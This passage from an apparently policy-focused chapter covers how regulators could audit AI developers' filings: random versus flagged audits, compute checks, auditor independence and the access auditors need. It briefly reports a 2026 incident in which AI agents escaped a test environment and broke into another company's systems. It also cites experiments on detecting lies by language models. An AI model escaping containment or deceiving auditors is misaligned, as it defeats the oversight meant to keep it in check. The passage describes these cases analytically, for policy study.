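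Full secrecy can also spread a small budget too thinly. Leitner and Williams mention Lazear (2006), which found that announcing which actions will be monitored can be better when penalties have little effect on people. Suppose a regulator can check one of ten items in a filing, and a developer reports an item truthfully only if the chance of a check is at least 30%. If the regulator picks the item secretly and at random, each item has a 10% chance of being checked, which is too low to deter a false report on any of them. If the regulator announces its choice in advance, the developer will report that item truthfully. The regulator would choose the item where a falsehood does the most harm, since the developer can still lie about the other nine.

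### Random audits

A *random audit* inspects a filing chosen by lot, whether or not it looks suspicious. It can reach a filer that has learned to pass the screen and show how much misreporting the screen misses.

The IRS selects returns at random in its National Research Program. It samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others, then weights the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners check the selected returns even if nothing looks wrong. The agency uses the findings to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the DIF formula. A screen built from random audits can detect kinds of misreporting that inspectors had not thought to look for, unlike fraud models built from the cases the SEC chose to pursue. Examiners still miss some hidden income, so the IRS adjusts its estimates upwards, but the size of that adjustment is uncertain.

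Random audits can be used to estimate the share of false reports that a screen catches. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns. Its screen flags 50, and audits find that 20 of them are false. The office then audits 100 of the other 950 at random and finds four false ones. That suggests about 38 false returns among the 950, so the screen caught about 20 of 58, or 34%. With only four false returns in the random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about a sixth to two-thirds.

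An AI regulator would have far fewer filings. In an invented case, it has 12 filers and can afford three audits a year. It audits two flagged filers and one drawn by lot from the other ten. A filer that is never flagged has a 10% chance of an audit each year, so its chance of at least one in five years is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If the regulator drew all three audits by lot, each filer would have a 25% chance of being audited in any year and a 76% chance of being audited at least once over five years. Which plan finds more false filings depends on whether the filers can evade the screen. Suppose two of the 12 filings are false each year.

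| Audit plan | False filings found per year if the screen flags one of the two | False filings found per year if both pass the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Two flagged filers and one by lot | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Three by lot | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mixed plan is better while the screen works but worse once filers know how to pass it. A regulator that cannot tell which is the case has a reason to keep some audits random.

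A 10% annual chance of an audit may still be too low. If inspectors can prove only half of the lies they examine, a developer that lies and passes the screen has a 5% chance of being caught, which is less than the 8.3% needed to deter the European developer in the earlier example. If each audit covered the last five years of filings, a false filing would have five chances of being audited. The chance of proving it false would rise to about 20%, provided that developers had to keep their records for five years.

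The regulator would learn very little about how well the screen works from one random audit a year. If five audits in five years found nothing false, as many as 45% of the unflagged filings could still be false, at 95% confidence. The regulator could learn more by also checking 25 randomly chosen claims from each company, which would produce 300 results a year. These would give a fair estimate of how many individual claims are false, though a single dishonest company could account for most of the false ones.

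### From a flag to a finding

The chapter on compute describes a developer that reported half its actual chip-hours and half its actual tokens. Suppose the regulator obtains the cloud company's invoice for that developer. The invoice lists twice the reported chip-hours, so the regulator flags the filing.

An official first asks the developer to explain the difference. The developer replies that it spent half the hours on experiments, which the European guidelines allow it to leave out. That could well be true, so the official asks for source records. The computer logs, which record when each job started and how many chips it used, show one continuous run of 13.3 million chip-hours.

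The next step is to repeat a measurement. Rerunning months of training is impractical, but the developer has probably saved copies of the model along the way. An inspector could restart training from one of these for an hour and measure the utilisation. If it is 40%, the logged hours imply 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the threshold. The regulator would then have strong evidence that the figure is false, but it wouldn't know whether anyone had lied. A formal investigation would look for evidence of lying in messages and interviews, as the SEC did when it found the Gentex email about keeping earnings at 27 cents. A penalty for deliberate deception would be justified only if the investigation found such evidence, although some laws also punish careless statements.

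A flag alone is weak evidence. Even with the fairly accurate screen in the earlier example of 200 filings, only 42% of the flagged filings were false. Suppose officials ask every company flagged by that screen for logs, and that 90% of honest companies and 30% of dishonest ones can supply convincing ones. Then 84% of the companies that fail to supply them have filed false reports, compared with 20% of those that succeed. The request separates the two groups far better than the screen did and takes little effort from anyone. But a company that falsified its logs in advance would pass both checks.

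### Powers under the new laws

The European Commission has the widest powers, including the fines described earlier. If the documents it demands are not enough to assess compliance, it can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It is less clear whether an evaluation could include restarting part of the training.

Random audits fit less easily into the European system. A provider chosen at random could cite the "strictly necessary" requirement and object that the Commission had no particular reason to ask for its documentation, whereas a flag from a statistical screen would supply a reason.

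In California, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model or demand training logs, but the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties, has general powers to subpoena records. New York's law largely follows California's. The independent audits in Illinois don't depend on a screen flagging a report.

It is unclear whether any regulator has used these powers against an AI developer. New York and Illinois cannot have, because their laws do not take effect until 2027. The Commission could request information without announcing it. California's law did not require a report on one of the most serious incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

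*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms can establish useful facts but depends heavily on the company's cooperation.

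### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors may have an incentive not to report violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. A plant could choose its auditor, so an auditor that reported a violation might lose a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator to divide plants at random into two groups, one of which kept the usual system. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent teams repeated some measurements, and auditors later earned more for accurate readings.

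Under the usual system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, while repeated measurements were often well above it. Auditors in the new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It still gives a strong reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois's audits could have the same problem if developers choose and pay the auditors there.

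Auditors would be harder to find for AI than they were in Gujarat. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, and a second team could repeat a chimney reading with ordinary equipment. But few organisations can test a leading AI model, and some of them depend on developers for access.

### The access auditors need

An auditor who can only send questions to a model may not notice if the developer interferes with the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. In half the cases, the simulated developer answered a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Another program then tried to detect the substitutions.

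The program's score is the chance that it rates a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the final yes-or-no answers, the program scored about 0.5 however many questions it asked. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, and access to its internal calculations added about another 0.11. More questions helped only up to about 100 per model.

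The results were different for other tasks. When the task was to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently, asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with reasonably large auditing programs, while access to the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the difference between the groups is visible in the answers.

Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. A program trained on 3,000 conversations scored 0.90 without access to the model's internal calculations. A program trained on only 100 conversations scored 0.92 when it could also see the last layer of those calculations, and one trained on 3,000 conversations with the same access scored 0.98. Deeper access added little for most models.

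These scores overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. The researchers had instructed the models to lie, and when they tested the programs on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. For some kinds, more access made the results worse. The experiments also concern model outputs, so they cannot establish whether a company's staff filed a false report. But they suggest that a law should match access to an audit's purpose. An auditor checking training compute needs logs and invoices far more than a model's internal calculations.

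### Developers' objections

Developers object that audits could expose trade secrets. This concern is legitimate. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and copy some of a model's abilities. Logs could also reveal how a company trains its models.

A regulator can reduce the danger by collecting less information. An inspector could read the logs at the developer's office and take away only the total compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes *confidential computing*, in which a developer and an evaluator agree on a program that runs on protected chips. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test questions, but each sees only the result. The board warns that the protection may not withstand a hostile government. The method also cannot prove that the developer supplied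 the right model, so someone has to check that separately.

An auditor can sometimes make up for shallower access by asking more questions, as in the test for unequal treatment. This was impossible in the test for substituted answers, because the auditor learned nothing from final answers alone. A developer that refuses all internal access is therefore asking the regulator to trust it on what the audit is meant to check.

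The other objection is cost, which falls partly on honest companies. With three audits a year among 12 filers, each company would be audited once every four years on average. If an audit cost a company $1 million, it would pay an average of $250,000 a year, or 0.05% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under Californian law. A delayed launch could cost far more, so inspectors should normally audit past filings without holding up new models. The burden would be greater for smaller developers, so the regulator could limit their random audits to a few claims.
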